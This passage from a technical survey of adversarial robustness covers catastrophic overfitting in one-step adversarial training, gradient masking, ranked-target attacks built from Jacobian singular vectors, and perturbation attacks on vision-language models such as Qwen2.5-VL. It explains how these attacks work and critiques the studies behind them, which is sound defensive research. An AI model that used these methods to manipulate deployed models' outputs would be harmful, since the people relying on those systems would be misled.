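An alignment of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees, and 0.05 to about 87 degrees. The directions of the FGSM and PGD perturbations diverged at the same time. After the collapse, the linear approximation at an image is almost useless for finding attacks. The network misclassifies about 13% of test images under FGSM, including those it gets wrong without an attack, and all of them under PGD.

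A network can be nearly linear at its random initial weights and lose that near-linearity during training. This network's alignment was 0.85 at initialization, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that in a wide random network with one convolutional layer it is at least 0.5. This initial alignment agrees with the theorems on random networks and explains why FGSM training works at first.

To see how, they repeated the experiment with a network of one convolutional layer with four filters. It collapsed in the same way at 10/255. One of its filters had turned into a version of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine-grained noise, and the weights into and out of that filter had grown far larger than the rest. Setting the filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, its value before the collapse.

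On clean images, most units fed by this filter received negative values and were off. A little noise switched nearly half of them on. For a network with a single filter and output weights of equal size, the alignment is

(units on at both images) / √(units on at the first × units on at the second).

If 20 of 1,000 units are on at the clean image, and the noisy image turns on another 480 without turning any off, the alignment is 20/√(20 × 500) = 0.2. The gradient at the clean image depends on only a few of the units that affect the gradient after a small step. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters that caused the collapse.

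The network became far less linear and lost all its robustness to PGD in the same epoch, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that networks are fragile because they are too linear. The network did become resistant to FGSM, as one would expect if non-linearity protected only against attacks that rely on a single gradient.

### Penalties on local non-linearity

One remedy is to train the network to stay nearly linear. The reason this can help follows from the definition of the approximation error. Let γ be the largest difference between the true loss and its linear approximation at any allowed perturbation. Then every perturbation δ within an ℓ∞ limit of ε satisfies

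L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁ + γ.

The right-hand side is small only if the clean loss, the gradient and the error γ are all small. When γ is small, the gradient at the clean image reliably measures how much an attack can raise the loss, so training can limit that increase by shrinking the gradient or by using one-step attacks. A small γ does not protect a network by itself, since an exactly linear function has γ = 0 and can still have a very large gradient.

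Qin and colleagues (2019) based a defence on this error. As Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe it, the method searches each image's neighbourhood for the perturbation at which the linear approximation is worst, and penalises the error there. The search takes several gradient steps, so the method needs about as much computation as PGD training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use a related penalty, which reduces curvature using the FGSM perturbation. Melamed and colleagues cite Qin's method among several results in which making a network more linear made it more robust.

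The gain was relative to undefended networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion wrote in 2020 that such penalties had not made networks more robust than standard adversarial training had. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their two-step PGD training with well-chosen settings produced more robust networks than Qin's method with the same number of steps. The two methods used different training schedules, so tuning may explain some of the difference.

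Their own penalty, GradAlign, is 1 minus the gradient alignment, computed from only two gradients, one at the image and one at a randomly perturbed copy. On CIFAR-10, adding it to FGSM training prevented the collapse at every limit they tested, up to 32/255, and in runs of up to 200 epochs. Up to 16/255, the resulting networks had the same clean accuracy as networks trained with ten-step PGD, and similar robustness. The penalty made almost no difference at limits of 6/255 or less, because plain FGSM training did not collapse at those limits. Training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM, since the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient.

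GradAlign is the best evidence that loss of linearity helps cause catastrophic overfitting rather than only resulting from it. Its penalty depends on the gradient's direction but not its length, so it can't protect the network simply by making the loss flatter. The penalty could still prevent the collapse through some other effect on the weights.

On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, FGSM training with a random start collapsed after three epochs, while plain FGSM and GradAlign did not. This reverses the order of the two FGSM methods on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat the ImageNet runs from other random starting weights because of the computation required.

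### When the gradient hides adversarial examples

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist near an image but the gradient at the image is useless or misleading for finding them. Catastrophic overfitting is one form of it. The gradient misleads a one-step attack, but a multi-step attack such as PGD still succeeds. Other forms of gradient masking can defeat PGD too.

Suppose an attacker can move an image by up to 0.5 left or right along a line. Moving right lowers the margin slowly, from 1 to 0.95. Moving left first raises it to 1.01 at a distance of 0.1, then lowers it steeply to −1 at a distance of 0.5. An attacker who uses the gradient at the image moves right, where the label never changes. PGD with small steps also moves right. It finds the adversarial examples on the left only if it starts from a random point beyond the small rise.

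Masking can also come from the loss function alone. Suppose a network's smallest margin at an image is 1.5, and someone multiplies all its logits by 100. No labels change, so the network is as fragile as before. But the margin is now 150, and the probability of the runner-up class is about 10⁻⁶⁵, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then zero, and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. The Jacobian is 100 times as large, but its singular vectors and the directions of the margin gradients are the same, so an attacker who follows the margin instead of the loss is unaffected. Following the margin would not help in the previous example, because there the margin itself is misleading.

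Because of masking, resistance to a weak attack is poor evidence of robustness. Wong and colleagues list several published defences that stronger attacks later broke, so they checked small MNIST networks with an exact method. It encodes the network as an optimisation problem and proves, for each image, whether any allowed perturbation changes the label. At a perturbation limit of 0.1, the network trained with a one-step attack from a random start was provably correct on 96.8% of images, compared with 96.7% for the network trained with PGD, which shows that one-step training can give real robustness. The exact method was too slow for a limit of 0.3 or for larger datasets.

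For larger networks, attacks that use no gradients can partly check for gradient masking. AutoAttack includes one such attack, Square, for this purpose. MALT uses only gradients, and on the nine defended networks it was tested on, it fooled the network on every image that AutoAttack did. Square therefore succeeded on no image where MALT failed. This is some evidence against masking in those networks, though an image that resists every known attack may still have adversarial examples.

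### Explanations and remedies since 2025

Researchers still disagree about why one-step training collapses. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* traces the collapse to "abnormal adversarial examples", which are training images whose loss falls after the FGSM step. The linear approximation never predicts a fall after an FGSM step, so it gets the sign of the change wrong for these images. A few of them appear before the collapse. In the reported experiments, a penalty that discourages them prevented the collapse and added negligible computation, much less than GradAlign adds.

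*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor. A network with a backdoor gives a particular answer whenever its input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. On this account, the network learns to treat the FGSM perturbation as a trigger instead of learning to ignore it. This would explain why accuracy under FGSM jumps to 86.7%, about the level of clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2022 that a linear classifier can often recover the correct label from the perturbation alone. A network that uses the perturbation in this way can classify the image correctly without being robust.

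*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that the weights drift in a direction that does not show up in the training loss. The researchers repeated plain FGSM training and saved the weights every 100 batches, along with their running average. Accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, and nothing in the training logs consistently predicted the drop. A developer who monitors only the training attack will therefore not notice the failure. Wong's group had proposed testing a small batch of training images with PGD during training and stopping when accuracy drops, but stopping early lowers clean accuracy.

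These three accounts are compatible. A network could drift unnoticed towards weights that detect the perturbation, and the abnormal examples would be the first images on which this happens. Linearity is not the cause of fragility in any of the three accounts, and the first relies on a failure of the linear approximation.

The remedies are more advanced than the explanations. *SORA* groups them into methods that add noise, methods that add a penalty, and methods that adapt the step size. One of the step-size methods adapts it separately for each image, according to how well the noise agrees with the gradient. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) also describes methods that start from gradients saved earlier in training or from universal perturbations. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) warns that many fast methods can still collapse.

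N-FGSM, one of the methods that add noise, is a problem for Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation of random starts. It draws its noise from a range wider than the attack limit and does not move the result back inside that limit. With noise of up to 2ε and a step of ε, the root-mean-square change per pixel value is about 1.5ε, so the training perturbations are longer than those of plain FGSM. Yet *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* credits N-FGSM with preventing the collapse. Shortening the perturbation is thus one way to avoid the collapse, but noise also seems to help in a way that does not depend on length. It may do so because training at widely scattered points around each image makes it harder for the network to develop a gradient that is misleading only at the image itself.

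## Attacks that use other singular vectors: ranked targets and vision-language models

Some attacks try to control a network's top K labels and their order, for example by making it rank a photograph of a dog as a car first, a tree second and a table third. This is much harder than causing any wrong label, which requires closing only one margin. Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, build such attacks from many singular vectors at once. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* moves even further from the top singular vector by linking attacks to the directions that some weight matrices shrink most.

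### Many margins at once

Let z(t) be the logit of class t, and let t₁ to t_K be the classes the attacker wants on top. The attack succeeds if

z(t₁) > z(t₂) > … > z(t_K) > every other logit.

With C classes, this gives C − 1 inequalities for any K, or 999 for ImageNet. When K is 1, most of them need no separate effort, because a target that scores above the predicted class usually scores above the rest too. When K is 30, the attacker must also put 30 classes in a chosen order, and those classes may be unrelated to the image.

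Moving an image along a single fixed direction can produce only a small share of the possible rankings. In the linear model, moving along v₁ changes every logit at a constant rate, so any two logits swap places at most once. A thousand classes form 499,500 pairs, so moving either way along v₁ can produce at most 499,501 orders in total. There are almost a billion ordered lists of three wrong classes (999 × 998 × 997), so v₁ can produce at most about one in 2,000 of them.

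Following the gradient of one combined loss causes a related problem. *QuadAttacK* (Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, 2023) gives an example with five classes. The attacker wants the order 2, 3, 1, and the network currently ranks the classes 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. The targets are already in the right order, and only classes 4 and 5 need to move below them. A standard loss adds up the amounts by which class 4 leads each target, so following its gradient lowers class 4 and raises all three targets, regardless of their order. The next step may produce 1, 3, 2, 4, 5, which puts the targets in the wrong order.

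The 2023 method keeps the inequalities separate. It solves them in the last hidden layer, where the logits are exactly linear in the activations, and then uses a backward pass to find a matching change to the image. With 60 steps, it raised the longest list that attackers could usually impose from about 10 classes to 20. But the smallest change to the hidden layer may not give the smallest change to the image.

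### The adversarial Jacobian

The 2025 method applies the inequalities to the image directly. Each inequality requires the difference between two logits to be positive, and the gradient of that difference is one row of the input Jacobian J minus another. Stacking these gradients gives the adversarial Jacobian,

A = RJ,

where each row of R has a 1 for the class that should rank higher, a −1 for the class that should rank lower, and zeros elsewhere. (The paper puts a minus sign in front, which leaves the singular values unchanged.) If g lists how far each difference has to rise, the linearised problem is to

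minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to Aδ ≥ g.

Suppose a network has three inputs, and its logits for cat, dog and truck are 2, 1 and 0. The rows of J are (0, −1, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). The attacker wants the reverse order, so truck minus dog and dog minus cat must each rise by 1. The rows of A are (2, −1, 0) and (−1, 2, 0), which point in largely opposite directions.

| Perturbation | Cat | Dog | Truck |
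|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.4, −0.2, 0), the shortest step that closes the gap between truck and dog | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (1, −1, 0), along the top singular vector | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| (−1, 1, 0), the opposite step | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| (1, 1, 0), the solution | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Closing one gap widens the other from 1 to 1.8. A step along the top singular vector, which is the same for J and A in this example, raises one difference by as much as it lowers the other, so no such step produces the required order. The solution lies entirely along the second singular vector, and a slightly longer step in that direction puts truck first, dog second and cat third.

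The third input has no effect on any logit, so changing it would only lengthen the perturbation. The general proof uses the same idea. Any perturbation splits into a part in the span of A's rows and a part perpendicular to all of them. The perpendicular part adds length without changing any of the required differences, so the shortest solution has no perpendicular part. The right singular vectors of A with non-zero singular values span the same space as its rows, so the shortest solution is a linear combination of them.

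This holds for every matrix, so it is not specific to neural networks. The singular vectors are one convenient set of axes for that space, and the solution could equally be described as a combination of logit gradients, as every loss gradient can. The result still narrows the search considerably. Paniagua and colleagues shorten the list of inequalities by keeping only the K targets, the 5K highest other logits and a smoothed maximum of the rest. For K = 30 this leaves 180 inequalities, so each step's solution lies in a subspace of at most 180 dimensions, out of the image's 150,528. A random perturbation would have about 0.12% of its squared length in that subspace.

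As printed, the shortened list also requires the 5K other classes to keep their current order, which the attack doesn't need. *QuadAttacK* had criticised an earlier method for imposing an order on classes outside the target list.

### Small singular values can get the largest weights

The span result doesn't say which singular vectors matter most. If the rows of A are independent and the shortest solution meets every inequality exactly, that solution is

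δ = Σ (uᵢ·g / σᵢ) vᵢ,

with the singular values and vectors of A. Here the weights are divided by σᵢ, whereas in the loss gradient they are multiplied by it. A direction with a small singular value moves the logits only slightly, so an attacker who needs that particular change has to take a long step along it. In the example, g is (1, 1), which has no component along u₁ and a component of √2 along u₂.

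Paniagua and colleagues suggest, as future work, a defence that strengthens a network along the singular vectors with large singular values. This may not work well, at least against attacks with long target lists, because the formula shows that such attacks may depend heavily on the other singular vectors. The paper doesn't report how much of each perturbation's length lies along each singular vector, a measurement that would settle whether they do.

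The paper's derivation also contains an error. After changing to singular-vector coordinates, it multiplies both sides of the inequalities by Uᵀ, the transposed matrix of left singular vectors. Multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it, and Uᵀ usually has negative entries. Suppose that in the example g were (1, −5), so that dog minus cat could fall by up to 5. The shortest solution is then (0.4, −0.2, 0), with length 0.45. Depending on the arbitrary signs of the singular vectors, the rewritten problem instead gives (1, −1, 0), (−2, −2, 0), (−1, −3, 0) or no perturbation at all. The span result still holds because it follows from the inequalities before this step.

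### Four ImageNet networks and up to 30 targets

Paniagua and colleagues tested the attack, which they call RisingAttacK, on two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) and two vision transformers (ViT-B and DEiT-B). They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, that all four networks classified correctly. For each K, they drew five random target lists and ran both their attack and the 2023 one for 30 and for 60 steps. The table gives success rates after 60 steps, with the 2023 method's rates in brackets.

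| K | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B | DEiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% (100.0%) | 100% (100%) | 93.9% (100.0%) | 97.9% (100%) |
| 10 | 99.4% (98.7%) | 100% (99.9%) | 99.4% (91.3%) | 100.0% (97.6%) |
| 20 | 83.1% (83.4%) | 98.1% (83.4%) | 98.6% (78.3%) | 99.6% (96.1%) |
| 30 | 66.4% (20.8%) | 40.7% (0%) | 95.3% (32.7%) | 51.5% (6.4%) |

The new attack's higher success rate is clearest on the longest lists. On shorter lists, its main advantage is smaller perturbations. On ResNet-50 with K = 20, where the two methods succeed about equally often, the average ℓ2 length is 3.7 for the new method and 10.1 for the old one. The largest change to any pixel value averages 0.028, just below the common limit of 8/255.

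The abstract's claim that RisingAttacK consistently beats its predecessor is based on a score that multiplies the ratio of success rates by an average ratio of perturbation sizes. On ViT-B with K = 5, RisingAttacK scores higher even though its success rate was 57.1% and its predecessor's was 99.8%. The two attacks also need different amounts of computation for the same number of steps. At K = 30, RisingAttacK needs the gradients of 181 logits at every step, and 60 steps took 17 seconds per image on ResNet-50, compared with 3.4 seconds for its predecessor. At K = 1, RisingAttacK was faster, taking 0.6 seconds compared with 5.3.

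RisingAttacK recomputes the Jacobian and solves the problem again as the image changes. Solving it once would be enough if the network were linear over the length of the attack. On ResNet-50 with K = 30, the attack succeeded on 0.2% of attempts after 30 steps and on 66.4% after 60. With one target, it succeeded on 99.9% of attempts at both step counts, but doubling the steps cut the average ℓ2 length from 0.92 to 0.61. On ViT-B with K = 5, however, doubling the steps slightly lowered the success rate, from 59.8% to 57.1%.

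Step counts are only a rough measure of non-linearity, because the method uses some steps to find any successful perturbation and others to shorten it. At each step, the method also trims the largest 0.5% of the changes, which Paniagua and colleagues suspect come from errors in the linear approximation, and clips pixel values to the valid range. The finished perturbation therefore combines singular vectors of several Jacobians, modified by trimming and clipping, and may not lie in the span for the original image.

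### Singular vectors as a probe of brain models

Neuroscientists use image networks to predict how parts of the brain respond to pictures, and each network again has many outputs. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* examines 14 such networks and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. Each network predicted the responses, in scans of four people, of brain regions that react most strongly to faces, bodies or scenes. The standard networks predicted these responses about equally well, so the researchers asked whether those networks were also sensitive to the same changes in a picture.

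For each network, they computed the Jacobian of the 50 most reliably predicted voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) with respect to the pixels, then compared the leading right singular vectors across networks. Among standard networks, the cosines between top singular vectors were close to zero, and the spaces spanned by all 50 vectors overlapped little. Adversarially trained networks were more similar to one another, but not very similar to the standard ones.

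A cosine near zero does not rule out transfer, because Liu's group found tiny cosines between the loss gradients of ImageNet networks whose attacks did transfer. But the brain study also tested transfer directly, using a single gradient step of ℓ2 length 5 that targeted the average response of the 50 voxels. Steps computed on one standard network had little effect on the others, so training the readouts on the same brain data had evidently not given the networks the same sensitive directions.

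The study also works out how much weaker v₁ is than the best attack on a single voxel, which follows that voxel's own gradient gᵢ. If φᵢ is the angle between gᵢ and v₁, a small step of length ε along v₁ changes the voxel's predicted response by

ε‖gᵢ‖ |cos φᵢ|,

whereas a step along gᵢ changes it by ε‖gᵢ‖. At an angle of 60 degrees, v₁ is half as effective for that voxel. The researchers add that all this holds only to first order. They use the singular vectors to describe local sensitivity and don't claim that the vectors predict how strong an attack will be at larger sizes.

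### Bottom singular vectors in vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written prompt and produces text. It represents patches of the picture and pieces of the text as vectors, called tokens, and passes them through many layers of weight matrices. The right singular vectors of each weight matrix W are directions in the space of token vectors that enter it, and W shrinks the bottom ones most.

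*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* tests Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5 on 100 ImageNet pictures, with ℓ∞ limits from 0.002 to 0.005. The prompt asked what the picture showed, and an attack counted as stronger the more it changed the meaning and wording of the answer. For a token vector h, the study measures alignment with a set of k singular vectors as

Σ (vⱼ·h)² / ‖h‖²,

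averaged over all tokens. This is the share of the vector's squared length that lies along those directions.

The researchers first used an existing attack that doesn't use singular vectors, at the largest limit. In the matrices that open each feed-forward block, which processes tokens one at a time, alignment with the bottom ten singular vectors rose, while alignment with the top ten stayed the same or fell. The attention layers, which pass information between tokens, did not show this shift. In two examples from Gemma 3, alignment with the bottom vectors rose gradually during the attack.

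They explain this as a loss of information. If a layer shrinks a token vector's component along some direction almost to zero, it passes on little of the information in that component, so an attack could succeed by moving the image's content into such directions. To find out how common these directions are, they computed the singular values of the weight matrices outside the attention layers.

| Model | Matrices | Smallest singular value below 0.001 | Largest singular value above 10 |
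|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 245 | 24.9% | 18.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 206 | 27.7% | 19.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 221 | 12.2% | 11.3% |

The table counts a matrix with one near-zero singular value the same as a matrix with hundreds, so it doesn't show how many near-zero directions an attacker could use.

The study also tried an attack that steers representations towards bottom singular vectors. It lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score for similarity of meaning by 8% to 20% more than the best of six other attacks did. The further reduction was at most 7.5% for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.8% for Gemma 3, and one of those six attacks did slightly better on Gemma 3 at the largest perturbation limit. The researchers link Qwen2.5-VL's large drop to it having the highest share of near-zero singular values, but their table shows that LLaVA-1.5 has the highest share. Gemma 3 has both the smallest drop and the lowest share, but three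 models are too few to establish a relation.

In a test on Qwen2.5-VL alone, steering representations towards the bottom singular vectors badly damaged the descriptions, while steering them towards the top ones caused only minor damage. This is better evidence that the bottom vectors matter than the shift observed under the older attack, because the researchers changed the direction deliberately. But if ordinary representations already lie largely along the top vectors, pushing them further that way may change them very little, which could also explain the result.

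### Whole representations and changes in them

These results are consistent with the claim that the input Jacobian's top singular vector moves the output most, though they seem to contradict it. The claim follows from algebra, so no experiment of this kind could refute it. The study also compares whole token vectors with the singular vectors of single weight matrices, while the claim is about image perturbations and the singular vectors of J, the Jacobian of the entire network.

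Suppose a weight matrix has singular value 10 along its first input coordinate and 0.1 along its second, and an attack changes a token vector from (3, 1) to (1, 1). The share of the vector's squared length along the bottom singular vector rises from 10% to 50%, so by the study's measure the representation has moved strongly towards the bottom. But the change is (−2, 0), which lies entirely along the top singular vector and alters the layer's output by 20, the most that any change of that length could. The bottom direction's share rose because the attack shrank the component along the top direction.

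One weight matrix is also a poor guide to the whole network, because successive layers are often misaligned. Transformers add each block's input to its output, so a signal that one matrix shrinks can still reach later layers through this skip connection. The results are compatible with the success of Yan and Tian's universal perturbations. Their attack aligns the disturbance at each layer with the top singular vectors of the weight matrices, whereas the vision-language attack aligns the whole representation with the bottom ones.

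To compare the two accounts, researchers could make three measurements on the same attacked pictures:

- the share of the image perturbation along each right singular vector of J, taking as outputs the logits for the next word of the answer
- the share of the change in each token vector, h(x + δ) − h(x), along each right singular vector of the weight matrix it enters
- the same shares for random perturbations of equal size

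Although there are many thousands of outputs, computing the leading singular vectors of J requires only forward and backward products with J. Roth et al. compared perturbations with singular vectors in this way on CIFAR-10, though at the penultimate layer of much smaller networks.

An intervention would test causation more directly. During a forward pass on an attacked image, researchers could remove the part of each token's change that lies along the bottom singular vectors and check whether the correct description returns. They could then repeat this with the top singular vectors and with random directions. If removing the bottom part restored the description, and the image perturbation lay mostly along the leading singular vectors of J, both accounts would be right about the same attack.
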